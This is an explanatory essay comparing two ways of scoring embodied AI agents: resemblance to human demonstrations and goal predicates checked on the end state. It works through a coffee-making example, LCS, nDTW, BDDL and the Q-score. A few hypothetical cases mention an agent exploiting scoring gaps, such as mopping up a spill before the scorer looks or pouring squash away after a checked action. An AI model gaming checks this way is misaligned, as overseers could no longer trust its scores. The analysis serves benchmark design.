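# Human demonstrations and goal predicates as standards for scoring embodied AI agents

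## What it means to score a robot against a person or against a result

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a real or simulated body and changes its surroundings. Examples include a robot that loads a dishwasher and a simulated figure that makes coffee in a simulated kitchen. Comparing two such agents requires a rule for scoring their attempts. One option is to record a person doing the task and measure how closely the agent follows that person's procedure. The other is to check only whether the task produced the right result, such as coffee in the cup.

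In *EGO2WORLD*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) from 101 cooking videos shot from the cook's point of view. Their software turns the videos' annotations into a symbolic kitchen where an agent can act and see what happens. Both the kitchen's rules and the agent's goals come from what the cook did. In an appendix on limitations, they concede that this "implicitly assumes that human execution order is a valid target for embodied agents", although an agent might reach the same physical outcome by another equally valid procedure. For a future version, they propose stating the required end conditions in a formal goal language, so that any sequence of actions that achieves them scores equally.

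The fix is harder to carry out than to state. It also may not fix the right thing, because people sometimes care how a robot does a job as well as whether it gets done.

### States, actions and goals

A world state is the positions, contents and conditions of all relevant objects at one moment. Whoever builds the test decides how much detail to include. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed putting objects into a required arrangement as a common test for embodied AI, and it describes a state by the position and orientation of every rigid part in the scene. That works for chairs and plates but not for liquids, and the paper puts pouring coffee outside the scope of its framework. Ego2World includes less geometry but more kinds of things. Its state is a graph whose nodes stand for objects, substances and areas of the kitchen, with links for relations such as containment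 and labels for conditions. A cup in the graph can be empty, be under the dispenser or hold coffee.

An action has preconditions, which must be true for it to work, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. In Ego2World, inserting a coffee capsule requires an open machine with no capsule in it and a capsule in the agent's hand. The effect is a loaded machine and an empty hand. Brewing requires a loaded machine, a cup under the spout and an empty hand, and its effect is brewed coffee in the cup. When a precondition fails, the simulator leaves the world unchanged and returns the first unmet condition to the agent.

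A policy is the program, usually a trained network, that turns what the robot observes into actions. A rollout is one attempt in which the policy's actions determine what the robot observes next, so an early mistake can put the robot in a situation that no demonstrator recorded. The agent normally observes only part of the world, but in simulation the scorer has access to all of it. This makes scoring much easier, though Batra and colleagues warn that such access may be infeasible on real hardware.

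A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a world state. *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023) gives two simple ones from the household simulator VirtualHome: OPEN(coffee maker) and ON(apple, table). A goal in that simulator consists of several predicates, and the agent has reached it only when all of them hold. More generally, a goal predicate is a logical formula that is true of exactly those world states that count as success. For the coffee task it might read:

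*Done(s)*: there is a cup *c* such that *contains(c, coffee)* is true in state *s*.

The scorer evaluates this formula on the end state, the state of the world when the attempt is over. Any cup can satisfy the formula, and the agent can take any route to it. Batra and colleagues define the acceptable goal states as all those in which every predicate on a finite list holds, and they explicitly place no restrictions on the states in between. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of household chores, similarly define an activity as a set of possible initial states and a set of acceptable goal states. The agent has to get from one of the initial states to any of the goal states.

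### Three uses of a demonstration

A human demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, whether on video, in virtual reality or by steering the robot (teleoperation). Researchers use these recordings to train policies, to infer goals and as a standard for scoring agents. One can object to the scoring without objecting to the training.

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition on 100 simulated household tasks, uses human demonstrations for training and goal conditions for scoring. Entrants receive 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each task, about 1,950 hours in all. He, Ye and colleagues trained their second-place system on all 20,000 demonstrations (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026). The scoring never compares a robot's actions with a demonstrator's. Each attempt receives a Q-score, the fraction of the task's goal conditions that hold, so an attempt that meets all of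 them scores 1. He and colleagues' system averaged 0.615 on the private test and fully completed 41.2% of its attempts.

Scoring by result also lets researchers compare agents that learned in different ways. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained one network on the demonstrations. For 14 of the tasks, they handed control to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which had practised on training versions of the task. On those 14, the agent averaged 0.639 and the network 0.108. The team chose these tasks because the agent had done better on them in trials, so the gap is weak evidence about which approach is stronger in general. Both numbers still measure the same thing, which would be hard to claim if the score were for resemblance to the demonstrators.

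The Challenge uses demonstrations in its scoring only to set a time limit, which is 1.5 times the demonstrators' mean time for the task. Srivastava and colleagues likewise report an agent's time and movement relative to a person's. These comparisons measure efficiency and don't take the order of the steps into account.

People can also give a robot a procedure at test time. In *RoboHarness* (2026), a person writes a prompt for each task that includes a way to accomplish it, and the official BEHAVIOR evaluator then scores the rollout by the task's goal conditions. The procedure is meant to help the robot, which can depart from it without lowering its score as long as it meets the goal conditions.

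A robot can also infer the goal from a demonstration and work out its own way to reach it. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a family of methods in which the demonstration informs where to get to and a separate controller decides how to get there. In *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019), the system watches a video of a person performing a task in a mock-up kitchen and infers a list of predicates that the person was trying to make true. A robot in a real kitchen then plans its own actions to make them true there. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers the intent shared by a handful of demonstrations, then plans afresh in a new scene. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), the agents get a task description and still frames from a successful demonstration, without the demonstrator's actions, and explore for 128 episodes per task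 to find their own method.

Inferring goals from demonstrations has weak points too. *GoalNet* (2022), which learns to predict goal predicates from people's plans, explicitly assumes that the demonstrations reach the goal and are optimal. If the person forgot something, the inferred goal may omit it as well. What a recording reveals also depends on why the person made it. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a study that dates from 2016, 60 people moved through a small grid to one of three possible goals. Some only had to get there. Others had to show a partner which goal held the reward, and they more often took the route that revealed their destination, on average 1.82 times out of 3, against 1.05 for those who were just doing the task. In a second experiment, with coloured tiles that were safe or carried a penalty, people who were teaching took detours through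 the safe colours and even looped between them.

Although a grid is very different from a kitchen, the result suggests that a recording made for teaching may be a better source for the goal but a worse standard for the procedure. A robot could score well by copying detours that were meant as signals to the watcher.

To score an agent against a demonstration, someone extracts a reference procedure, the ordered list of actions in the demonstration, and compares the agent's actions with it. Ego2World does this with an action overlap score, which measures how many of the agent's actions match the reference. It also measures the final state, but Cheng and colleagues derive the goal states by executing the recorded sequence in a clean copy of the simulated kitchen, so those measures also depend on the person's procedure.

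When more than one person demonstrates a task, it is unclear whose order should count. Larchenko and colleagues found that demonstrators do some parts of a task, such as sorting items, in varying order. For training, the researchers merged those parts into stages with no fixed sequence. A scorer who wanted a single reference would have to pick one person's sequence and mark the others down.

A robot can also follow a demonstration without following its steps. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) show a robot a video of a person performing a task, with no other description of it, and distinguish four levels of fidelity according to how far the robot's own scene differs from the one in the video. In their example, a person steeps a tea bag. If the robot has the same objects in the same places, it should reproduce the motion. If the tea bag has been moved, it should reach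 the same final state by a different path. If it has loose leaves instead of a bag, only the task of making tea carries over, and if it has only matcha powder, only the purpose does. Past the lowest level, fidelity to the demonstration means something like fidelity to its result. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues score success with goal predicates, which the robot never sees, and human judges separately rate the quality of the imitation from 0 to 10.

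### The coffee example

The example below illustrates the disagreement. The reference procedure R follows Ego2World's coffee task, in the order of a successful run by one of the benchmark's agents, leaving out the walking and a failed first attempt to insert the capsule. We treat R as if it had been recorded from a person. Plans A and B are invented for illustration.

| Step | R | Plan A | Plan B |
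|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the machine | place the cup under the spout | open the machine |
| 2 | take a capsule | take a capsule | take a capsule |
| 3 | insert the capsule | open the machine | insert the capsule |
| 4 | place the cup under the spout | insert the capsule | switch on |
| 5 | switch on | switch on | wait |
| 6 | wait | wait | |

Plan A makes coffee. When the agent inserts the capsule, the machine is open and empty and the capsule is in hand. When brewing starts, the machine is loaded and the cup is in place. The agent can open the machine while holding the capsule because Ego2World's agents have two hands. Plan B follows R except that it leaves out the cup, so no coffee ends up in one. Under Ego2World's brewing rule nothing happens, and in a real kitchen the coffee would run into the drip tray.

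How the two plans compare with R depends on the measure. If the scorer only counts which actions occur, Plan A matches six of six and Plan B five of six. If order matters, a natural measure is the longest list of actions that appears in the same order in both procedures, with gaps allowed. Plan B, which fails, then scores five, while Plan A, which works, scores only four because its cup step comes first and two other steps are swapped.

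Only a few orderings matter here. The agent must open the machine and take the capsule before inserting it, and it must insert the capsule and place the cup before switching on the machine and waiting. These requirements form a partial order, a set of "this before that" conditions that leaves all other ordering free. Eight sequences of the six actions satisfy it, including R.

### Three positions and five questions

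There are three positions on how to score such attempts:

- Score against the demonstration: the more closely an attempt follows the reference procedure, the better it is.
- Score the end state: an attempt succeeds if a formally written goal predicate is true when it is over, whatever the agent did to get there.
- Score the end state plus conditions on the way there: an attempt succeeds if the goal predicate is true at the end and the agent also met stated path conditions, such as "never spill water on the counter" or "cup in place before switching on".

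In the coffee example, Plan A passes and Plan B fails under both of the last two positions. The two give different results if an agent floods the counter while making the coffee, then mops up before the scorer looks. Which position is right depends on five questions.

1. Are human demonstrations correct enough to serve as a standard? If the person behind R had forgotten the cup, Plan B would be a perfect match.
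2. Does resemblance to a demonstration predict a completed task? Plans A and B show that the two can come apart, but constructed cases can't show how often that happens with real agents.
3. Is the end state all that people want from the robot? Someone who finds coffee in the cup may still object to how it got there.
4. Can anyone write a goal without bringing the demonstrated procedure back in? If the author of the goal simply copies down how the kitchen looked when the person finished, the formula may also demand a used capsule in the machine and reject coffee from a cafetière.
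5. Can a scorer check goal predicates reliably? "The cup contains coffee" is a lookup in a symbolic simulator, while in a real kitchen a camera or a person has to judge it.

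## The case for scoring against a human demonstration

When someone makes coffee in a kitchen, they show that a person can do it there, whereas a written goal might be impossible because the kitchen has no coffee capsules. Even researchers who score by result use demonstrations to check that tasks are possible. In *WatchAct*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 3,000 tasks in which a robot watches a video of a person and then follows an instruction about it. They score the final arrangement of objects, but their quality check includes having someone steer the simulated robot to the goal. A video of a human cook is weaker evidence that a robot can do the task, because the cook has two hands and the robot may have only one gripper.

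A demonstration also includes requirements that nobody wrote down. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a cook takes spice jars out of a drawer and leaves them scattered on the counter. A robot can "put everything back where it came from" only if it saw where each jar came from. *MEMORA* (Yu, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar point that the meaning of "prepare a drink" depends on which drink, which cup and what order the person usually chooses. People leave things out even when they try to describe a chore in full. *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the household simulator, notes that someone might tell a friend to switch on the television and watch it from the sofa, without mentioning the remote control or sitting down. The team therefore had online workers turn such descriptions into programs that list every step a robot would need.

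An October 2026 revision of Ego2World, by Cheng and colleagues, traces one task from video to scoring rule. The narration describes pouring "a small 1/20th measure of squash" into a glass, but the goal condition checks only that the glass contains squash, so a glass of undiluted concentrate would pass. A reference procedure with the step "pour squash into the glass" also omits the quantity. The example is therefore a good argument for consulting the recording itself, but a weaker one for any score that compares lists of actions.

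The same revision suggests that a sufficient end state is often hard to specify. Only 34 of its 105 planning tasks have a condition on the final state of the kitchen. For the other 71, the researchers judged that the video evidence and the simulator's attributes didn't support a sufficient condition, so they check instead that the agent carried out certain actions on certain objects.

Finally, comparing two lists of actions requires no simulator or robot. In Puig and colleagues' study, workers wrote programs using 75 kinds of action, but the simulator could animate only the 12 most common, so most of the workers' programs wouldn't run in it. The researchers could still score a model that wrote programs from descriptions by comparing its programs with the workers'. The model's best version averaged 0.447 out of 1. To check the score, the researchers had five workers rate each of 40 animated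 performances that had scored between 0.5 and 1. The ratings broadly agreed with the scores, though some perfect matches got poor ratings, perhaps because of clumsy animation.

### Measuring resemblance

Suppose the reference procedure *R* has *n* actions and the agent's procedure *Q* has *m*. Four measures are common:

- **Position match** = (number of positions at which *Q* and *R* have the same action) / max(*m*, *n*).
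- **Longest common subsequence (LCS)** = (length of the longest same-order match, gaps allowed) / max(*m*, *n*). This is the VirtualHome score.
- **Action F1** = 2*c* / (*m* + *n*), where *c* is the number of actions the two have in common, in any order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (*c*/*m*) and recall (*c*/*n*).
- **Edit distance** = (smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns *Q* into *R*) / max(*m*, *n*). Lower is closer.

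Here are the two coffee plans, where Plan A makes coffee in an unusual order and Plan B forgets the cup:

| Measure | Plan A (works) | Plan B (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Position match | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Longest common subsequence | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Action F1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Edit distance (lower is closer) | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Plan B, which fails, still scores higher than Plan A, which works, on common subsequence. It also scores better on edit distance, because it needs only one insertion to match the demonstration, while Plan A needs three edits. Only F1 ranks Plan A higher, and only slightly.

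Position match is the most fragile of these. An agent that wiped the counter and then copied R exactly would score 0, because every action would come one place late. The measure makes more sense when the model predicts each action from a given point in an expert's run, since an extra action then can't shift the later ones. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports three measures for its offline navigation tests: the share of actions predicted correctly, an F1 score averaged over action types, and the percentage of episodes in which every action is identical to the expert's, which plans A and B would both fail.

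The choice of denominator also matters. *Mapping Language to Programs using Multiple Reward Components with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Srivastava, 2021) includes an example of a generated program that contains all of the expert's commands in the right order, along with irrelevant and repeated ones. Its common subsequence with the expert's program is as long as possible, but dividing by the length of the longer program lowers the score for the extra commands. Ghosh and Srivastava also penalize irrelevance and repetition separately during training. They warn that none of their evaluation metrics explicitly captures whether the task gets done.

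Many robot policies output movements instead of named steps, and two movements are almost never identical. For these, researchers can use action error, the average distance between the policy's movement and the demonstrator's in the same recorded situation:

action error = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖π(*o*ₜ) − *a*ₜ‖

Here *o*ₜ is what the robot observed at moment *t* of the recording, π(*o*ₜ) is the movement the policy outputs for it, *a*ₜ is what the demonstrator did, and *T* is the number of moments. Action error can't be computed for the coffee plans, because they don't specify any movements. The measure suits behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to output what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. The robot doesn't have to move for the error to be computed, but finding out whether a policy with low error works requires rollouts.

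### When the route is the task

The case for scoring an agent on its resemblance to a human demonstration is strongest when someone has asked for the task to be done in a particular way. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision-Language Navigation*, distinguish goal-oriented instructions, such as "bring me a spoon", from route-oriented ones, which describe the way. Both kinds occur in the same simulated buildings, so whether to score resemblance depends on the request.

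Room-to-Room is a route-oriented dataset with 21,567 English instructions for 7,189 routes through photographed buildings. Researchers mostly scored agents on whether they reached the goal, using success rate, which is the share of attempts that end near the goal, and success weighted by path length (SPL), which also penalizes long detours. Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) object in *Stay on the Path* that every reference route in the dataset is the shortest path to its goal, so an agent that heads straight for the goal will follow the route by accident.

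To separate the two, they joined pairs of routes end to end into a new dataset, Room-for-Room. In the buildings kept out of training, its reference routes average 20.2 metres, though the direct way to the goal averages only 10.1. They also defined a measure of route fidelity, coverage weighted by length score (CLS):

coverage = average over the points *r* of *R* of exp(−*d*(*r*, *Q*) / *D*)

CLS = coverage × length score

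*R* and *Q* are now paths, *d*(*r*, *Q*) is the distance from a reference point to the nearest point on the agent's path, and *D* is how close to the goal an agent must stop to succeed. Multiplying the reference length by the coverage gives an expected length *E*. If the agent's path has length *L*, the length score is *E* / (*E* + |*E* − *L*|). In one illustration, an agent that ignores the instructions and goes straight to the goal gets a perfect SPL of 1.0 and a CLS of 0.23. Another agent stays near the winding reference route and gets an SPL of 0.17 and a CLS of 0.87.

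Jain and colleagues then trained one agent to reach the goal and another to reach it while matching the route. In unfamiliar buildings, the goal-trained agent arrived slightly more often (28.6% against 26.1%) and had the higher SPL (10.2 against 7.7, out of 100), but its CLS was far lower (20.4 against 34.6). Anyone choosing between them by arrival rate would have picked the agent that followed the instructions less well. When the researchers cut each instruction to about its last five words, the goal-trained agent's CLS stayed at 20.4, while the other's fell from 34.6 to 25.3.

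This finding suggested that scoring arrival alone is inadequate, but the unchanged score of 20.4 is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that walked at random got 22.3, so the goal-trained agent's score had little room to fall. In buildings that agent knew from training, its CLS did fall, from 40.4 to 35.1. The better evidence is that the two kinds of score rank the agents differently.

A robot's route can matter even when it reaches its goal. Jain and colleagues give the example of search and rescue, where the direct path could take a robot through an area more likely to collapse. If the rescuers know where that area is, they could instead write a rule against entering it. A demonstrated or described route is most useful when whoever does the scoring doesn't know the reasons for it, or when there are too many to list.

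CLS has a gap of its own, in that it ignores the order in which the agent visits the points. On a route that ends where it starts, a robot could walk the loop backwards and get a perfect score. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, fix this with a technique long used in speech processing. Dynamic time warping pairs up the points of the two paths in order, first with first and last with last. One point can pair with several neighbours on the other path, but no point can go unpaired. Among all such pairings *W*, it takes the one with the smallest total distance:

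DTW(*R*, *Q*) = min over *W* of Σ *d*(*r*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ), summed over the pairs (*i*, *j*) in *W*

nDTW(*R*, *Q*) = exp(−DTW(*R*, *Q*) / (|*R*| · *D*))

|*R*| is the number of points in the reference path, and dividing by |*R*| · *D* makes scores comparable across environments. The normalised score (nDTW) is 1 for a perfect match. In Ilharco and colleagues' indoor experiments *D* is 3 metres, so if the points pair off one to one and every pair is 3 metres apart, the score is exp(−1), or 0.37. Exact matching is much harsher on near misses. Jain and colleagues show two paths that both get zero on a success-weighted edit distance, although one of them runs close to the reference and has a CLS of 0.89.

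Ilharco and colleagues also multiply nDTW by 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it didn't, which gives success weighted by nDTW (SDTW). To test the measures, they asked nine people to imagine they had told a robot to follow a reference path, then to rank sets of five simulated paths by which they would want the robot to take. nDTW agreed with the rankings better than CLS did in 162 sets and worse in 46. SDTW agreed better than plain success rate did in 219 sets and worse in 16. These results strongly support time warping as a measure of route-following, but they are little evidence of whether people generally want a robot to follow a particular route, because the question told participants that they had asked for one.

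The method works on any sequence if a distance is defined between its elements. For the coffee plans, let the distance between two actions be 0 if they are the same and 1 otherwise, and let *D* be 1. Then nDTW is 0.61 for Plan A and 0.85 for Plan B, which again ranks them in the wrong order. SDTW multiplies these scores by success, giving 0.61 and 0, which corrects the ranking. But the scorer now needs a way to check whether a plan succeeded, and Plan A still loses more than a third of its marks for the order of its actions, although nobody asked for a particular order.

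The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022) has since adopted the distinction, listing CLS and SDTW under path fidelity, separately from measures of arrival. Household benchmarks haven't always done the same. In 290 of Li and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to reproduce the person's sequence of actions, which seems ideal for scoring by resemblance. But even for these tasks, they score plans by the resulting object states, so a plan that reaches the same arrangement in another order would presumably pass.

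### Kitchen routines and simulated drivers

MEMORA shows what scoring by resemblance looks like in a current household benchmark. The system watches first-person video of someone's kitchen, builds a memory of the objects and habits in it, and writes plans for requests such as "Help P03 clean the washing up bowl in the sink" (P03 is one of 18 people in the recordings). No simulator of these kitchens is involved. Yu and colleagues score the order of a plan by its verbs:

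OrderExec = LCS(verbs of the plan, verbs of the reference) / (number of verbs in the reference)

For 207 tasks based on something the person did on camera, the reference is a routine that the memory software condensed from the recordings. For another 153, which the person never did, the reference is a five-step plan written by a language model. The overall planning score is the average of OrderExec, the share of key objects mentioned in the plan being scored, and a measure of how well that plan reflects the person's preferences.

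The order scores are low. With the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as planner, full MEMORA averaged 0.091 on the familiar tasks, against 0.072 for the same model with no memory. On the new tasks, the figures were 0.243 and 0.175. A plan that has a tenth of the reference verbs in order may be a bad plan, or a good one that divides the work into different steps. Language models' plans may also resemble each other more than they resemble people's routines. That would help explain the higher scores on the new tasks, but the tasks themselves also differ.

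The formula also misses two kinds of error. It divides by the length of the reference alone, so adding twenty useless steps doesn't lower the score. And it compares only verbs, so picking up a sponge counts the same as picking up a knife. The object score partly makes up for this by measuring whether the right objects appear somewhere in the plan, but not whether they are paired with the right verbs.

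Simulated traffic offers a cleaner case for human-likeness. Developers of self-driving cars test them among simulated road users, whose job is to behave as people do. No end state captures that. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, scores programs that control such road users by comparing them with recorded drivers. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, explains how. The program runs each traffic scene 32 times. The scorer turns features of the simulated driving, such as speed and distance to the nearest object, into histograms, and looks up how probable the recorded driver's behaviour is under each one:

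realism = Σₖ *w*ₖ · (average probability of the recorded values of feature *k*)

There are nine features with fixed weights *w*ₖ. Collisions and leaving the road make up half of the total.

Comparing histograms is more forgiving than comparing two paths point by point, since a driver can brake a second later and still produce a similar histogram. Cornelisse credits the challenge for this. On scenes without recorded collisions or off-road driving, replaying the human's driving 32 times scored 0.82, and a random policy scored 0.454.

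One problem is that the safety features record only whether an event happened during a run, not how often. Adding one collision to each of the 32 runs therefore cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single run barely changed it. Cornelisse then used 5,000 random scenes to compare an exact copy of the recorded driving with a copy in which nobody crashes or leaves the road. The crash-free copy scored 0.72, far below the exact copy. Many of the recorded crashes are probably labelling errors, so the exact copy is rewarded for reproducing mistakes in the data.

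Cornelisse adds that 0.72 would rank 35th of 36 on the challenge's leaderboard, though the comparison is rough because scores vary between sets of scenes. Cornelisse also notes that the organisers present the challenge as a test of matching human behaviour, not of driving well. A simulated driver who never errs may be a poor stand-in for real drivers, but this defence covers only errors that people actually made. Cornelisse suggests treating collisions and leaving the road as hard constraints and measuring human-likeness separately.

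### One recording among many

People do the same chore in very different ways. Puig and colleagues compared 69 programs that people wrote for "make coffee" and found an average common-subsequence score of 0.26 between pairs. The average was 0.40 for "watch TV" and just 0.04 for "clean". Some of this variation reflects how finely people divided the work, and they wrote the programs without doing the chores. Still, if one person's program for making coffee scores about a quarter against another's, we can learn very little about an agent from its low score against a single reference.

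The usual reply is to collect several references and score the plan against only the closest one. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023) does this for VirtualHome. When an activity has more than one solution, the model gets its highest LCS score against any of them. In the coffee example, suppose a second person takes the capsule before opening the machine. Plan A scores 0.83 against that recording, which ties it with Plan B. If the references covered all eight valid orders, Plan A would score 1.00.

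But Plan B still scores 0.83. More references raise the scores of working plans that someone happened to record, but they don't lower the scores of near copies that fail. The number of valid orders also grows very quickly, reaching 3,628,800 for someone setting out ten cups. And more capsule recordings won't help an agent that makes good coffee in a cafetière.

Another reply is to ignore order, as F1 does. This ranks the two plans correctly, but F1 gives 1.00 to all 720 orderings of the six actions in R, and only eight of those meet the ordering requirements. F1 also treats every action as equally important. An agent that follows R exactly, then wipes the counter and puts away the box of capsules, scores 0.86 because of the two extra actions, while Plan B, with no cup and no coffee, scores 0.91.

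Cheng and colleagues' revision goes further in this direction for the 71 tasks without a condition on the final state. It lists the actions that must succeed, the objects they must involve, acceptable alternatives and minimum counts, without requiring the complete reference sequence. This keeps what seems essential in the demonstration, but someone has to decide what that is. The revision also checks only that an action succeeded when the agent did it, so an agent asked to pour squash into a glass could pour it, tip it down the sink and still pass.

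## The case for scoring the end state with a goal predicate

If an agent pours squash into a glass and then tips it down the sink, it will fail a goal predicate that requires squash in the glass at the end. Checking this doesn't require a recording of anyone pouring squash. The BEHAVIOR benchmark by Srivastava and colleagues scores the end state in this way, so it accepts methods that no demonstrator thought of.

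Srivastava and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks partly because their goals were too narrow. Many defined success by exact positions, which is far more specific than how people think about chores. Someone who asks for a book on the shelf usually doesn't mind whether it stands upright or lies flat. Both satisfy the goal "the book is on the shelf", but only one would match a recorded final position.

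A goal also carries over to new settings. BEHAVIOR's software generates many versions of each activity by varying the home, objects and starting positions, and the same goal applies to all of them. A recording of someone walking to the fridge is of little use as a standard in a home where the fridge is somewhere else.

The robot's body can change too. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 lets entrants replace the standard two-armed robot with another that the simulator supports, and use any type of policy. An unfamiliar robot's joint movements would be hard to compare with those of the demonstrators, but a scorer can still check whether the book is on the shelf.

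### From a chore to a formula

BEHAVIOR's original 100 activities come from the American Time Use Survey. Srivastava and colleagues define each activity in BDDL, the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language, which borrows its notation for states from PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language (1998). A PDDL description also lists the available actions, with their preconditions and effects, so that a planning program can search for a sequence that reaches the goal. BDDL describes states but not actions, which the robot carries out in a physics simulator.

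An author builds a goal in four steps:

1. List the objects and give each one a category. The categories come from WordNet, a database of word senses, so *water.n.06* means the sixth noun sense of "water".
2. Describe the objects with predicates. A one-place predicate is about a single object, as in *cooked(apple)*. A two-place predicate relates two objects, as in *ontop(apple, table)*. The simulator decides whether each is true by looking up physical quantities, such as the apple's temperature.
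3. Join these statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if".
4. Use quantifiers to talk about whole categories. "For all" requires something of every apple, and "there exists" requires it of at least one.

BEHAVIOR includes a goal for packing a lunch. The hamburger and the apple start in the fridge, and the water and an empty basket start on the worktop. The goal is for the hamburger, the water and the apple to be in the basket and the basket to be on the worktop.

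Serving hors d'oeuvres needs more of the language. There are two trays, two sausages and two cherries, and the goal has two parts:

- There exists a tray *t* such that every sausage is on *t* and no cherry is on *t*.
- There exists a tray *u* such that every cherry is on *u* and no sausage is on *u*.

The robot can choose which tray is for the sausages. If a person had demonstrated the task with the sausages on the left-hand tray, a scorer who used the final arrangement as the standard would have required the left-hand tray.

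Srivastava and colleagues hired freelancers to write these goals, to keep their own biases out of them. The freelancers, who needed no background in logic, read the name of an activity and assembled its start and goal from blocks in a visual editor. They could press a button to check that simulated homes could accommodate the start and that the goal was feasible. Each activity has two definitions written this way, which allows for some disagreement about what the chore involves.

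The coffee goal is much shorter. In BDDL's style of notation, with *contains* as an illustrative predicate, it is:

(exists (?cup - cup) (contains ?cup coffee))

The question mark introduces a variable, and the word after the dash gives its category. The formula is true if at least one cup contains coffee.

The demonstrated procedure R and Plan A both score 1, while Plan B, which omits the cup, scores 0. This corrects the ranking by longest common subsequence, which put Plan B ahead of Plan A. Coffee from a cafetière also scores 1, even if no one has recorded a person using one.

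But the goal alone doesn't define the task. If yesterday's coffee is still in a cup on the table, a robot can meet the goal without moving. This is one reason to define an activity by both its possible initial states and its acceptable end states. For the coffee task, no cup should contain coffee at the start.

The score also depends on when the state is checked. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well language models plan for simulated robots, counts a condition on the state as reached if it is true at any moment of the attempt. A robot that fills a cup and then knocks it over would pass under this rule but fail under that of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which counts the conditions that hold when the attempt ends.

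### Two apples and two jars

Suppose someone wants two apples in two jars, one in each. The obvious formula, "for every apple there exists a jar that it is in", doesn't capture this, because it is also true if both apples are in the same jar.

To make such goals easy for the freelancers to write, BDDL adds a quantifier called "forpairs":

(forpairs (?apple - apple) (?jar - jar) (inside ?apple ?jar))

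This is true if the apples and jars can be paired one-to-one so that every paired apple is in its jar and the pairing uses either all the apples or all the jars. With three apples and two jars, it holds once each jar has an apple, and the third apple can stay on the table. Of two related quantifiers, one requires at least *n* objects and the other at least *n* pairs.

To score an attempt, the software has to turn this general formula into statements about the particular apples and jars in the room. Each such statement, or its negation, is called a literal. A grounding is a list of literals that would together satisfy the goal. Here there are two:

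- C₁: apple 1 is in jar 1, and apple 2 is in jar 2.
- C₂: apple 1 is in jar 2, and apple 2 is in jar 1.

Srivastava and colleagues call converting a goal predicate into groundings "flattening". "For all" becomes a list of literals that must all be true, while "there exists" and "forpairs" become a choice between alternatives. Taking every combination of these choices gives the full set of groundings. An attempt succeeds if every literal in at least one grounding is true.

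The same expansion gives the rule for partial credit, the Q-score:

Q(*s*) = max over *i* of (number of literals in Cᵢ that are true in state *s*) / (number of literals in Cᵢ)

The scorer calculates the fraction of each grounding that is true in the end state and takes the highest as the Q-score. Suppose a person demonstrated the task by putting apple 1 in jar 1 and apple 2 in jar 2. The table compares the Q-score with a score that requires the same pairing.

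| End state | C₁ | C₂ | Q-score | Demonstrated pairing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple 1 in jar 2, apple 2 on the table | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Apple 1 in jar 2, apple 2 in jar 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both apples in jar 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Apple 1 in jar 1, apple 2 in jar 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the robot has done half the job but gets no credit under the fixed pairing because it used the "other" jar. In the second row, it has finished the job and still gets no credit.

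The number of groundings grows as fast as the number of valid orders for setting out cups. But nobody has to record them, because the formula stays one line long. A scorer doesn't need to check them all either, because standard matching algorithms can find the best pairing directly.

Groundings also help in scoring goals that a language model writes. Li, Zhao and colleagues ask models to turn an English instruction into a formal goal that names particular objects. The reference goal may contain quantifiers, so they expand it into a set of simple goals, each sufficient for the original, and compare the model's answer with those. A model that writes C₂ should do as well as one that writes C₁.

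### Partial credit

Srivastava and colleagues introduced partial credit because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how far an attempt got. They also used partial credit as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding it for what it achieves. An agent rewarded only for finishing a long chore may never receive a reward.

The Q-score can give partial credit only when a goal's groundings contain more than one literal. With three cups in the kitchen, the coffee goal has three groundings, but each contains a single literal, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Plan B does everything except place the cup and scores 0, the same as a robot that never enters the kitchen. In BEHAVIOR, an activity's shortest grounding has between one and 25 literals. Some activities with a single literal are still long jobs, such as cleaning a bathtub.

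*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), an earlier benchmark, tested agents on written instructions in simulated rooms. A planning program, not a person, produced its "expert demonstrations". The researchers first wrote goal conditions in PDDL, and the program then found a way to satisfy them. Afterward, the researchers paid people to describe the resulting videos.

Their example task is "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", which has four conditions:

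1. Someone has sliced a potato.
2. A potato slice is hot.
3. A potato slice is on a counter.
4. The same slice is both hot and on a counter.

An agent that slices a potato and moves a cold slice to the counter meets the first and third conditions, so it scores 2 out of 4. Task success, which Shridhar and colleagues report separately, requires all four.

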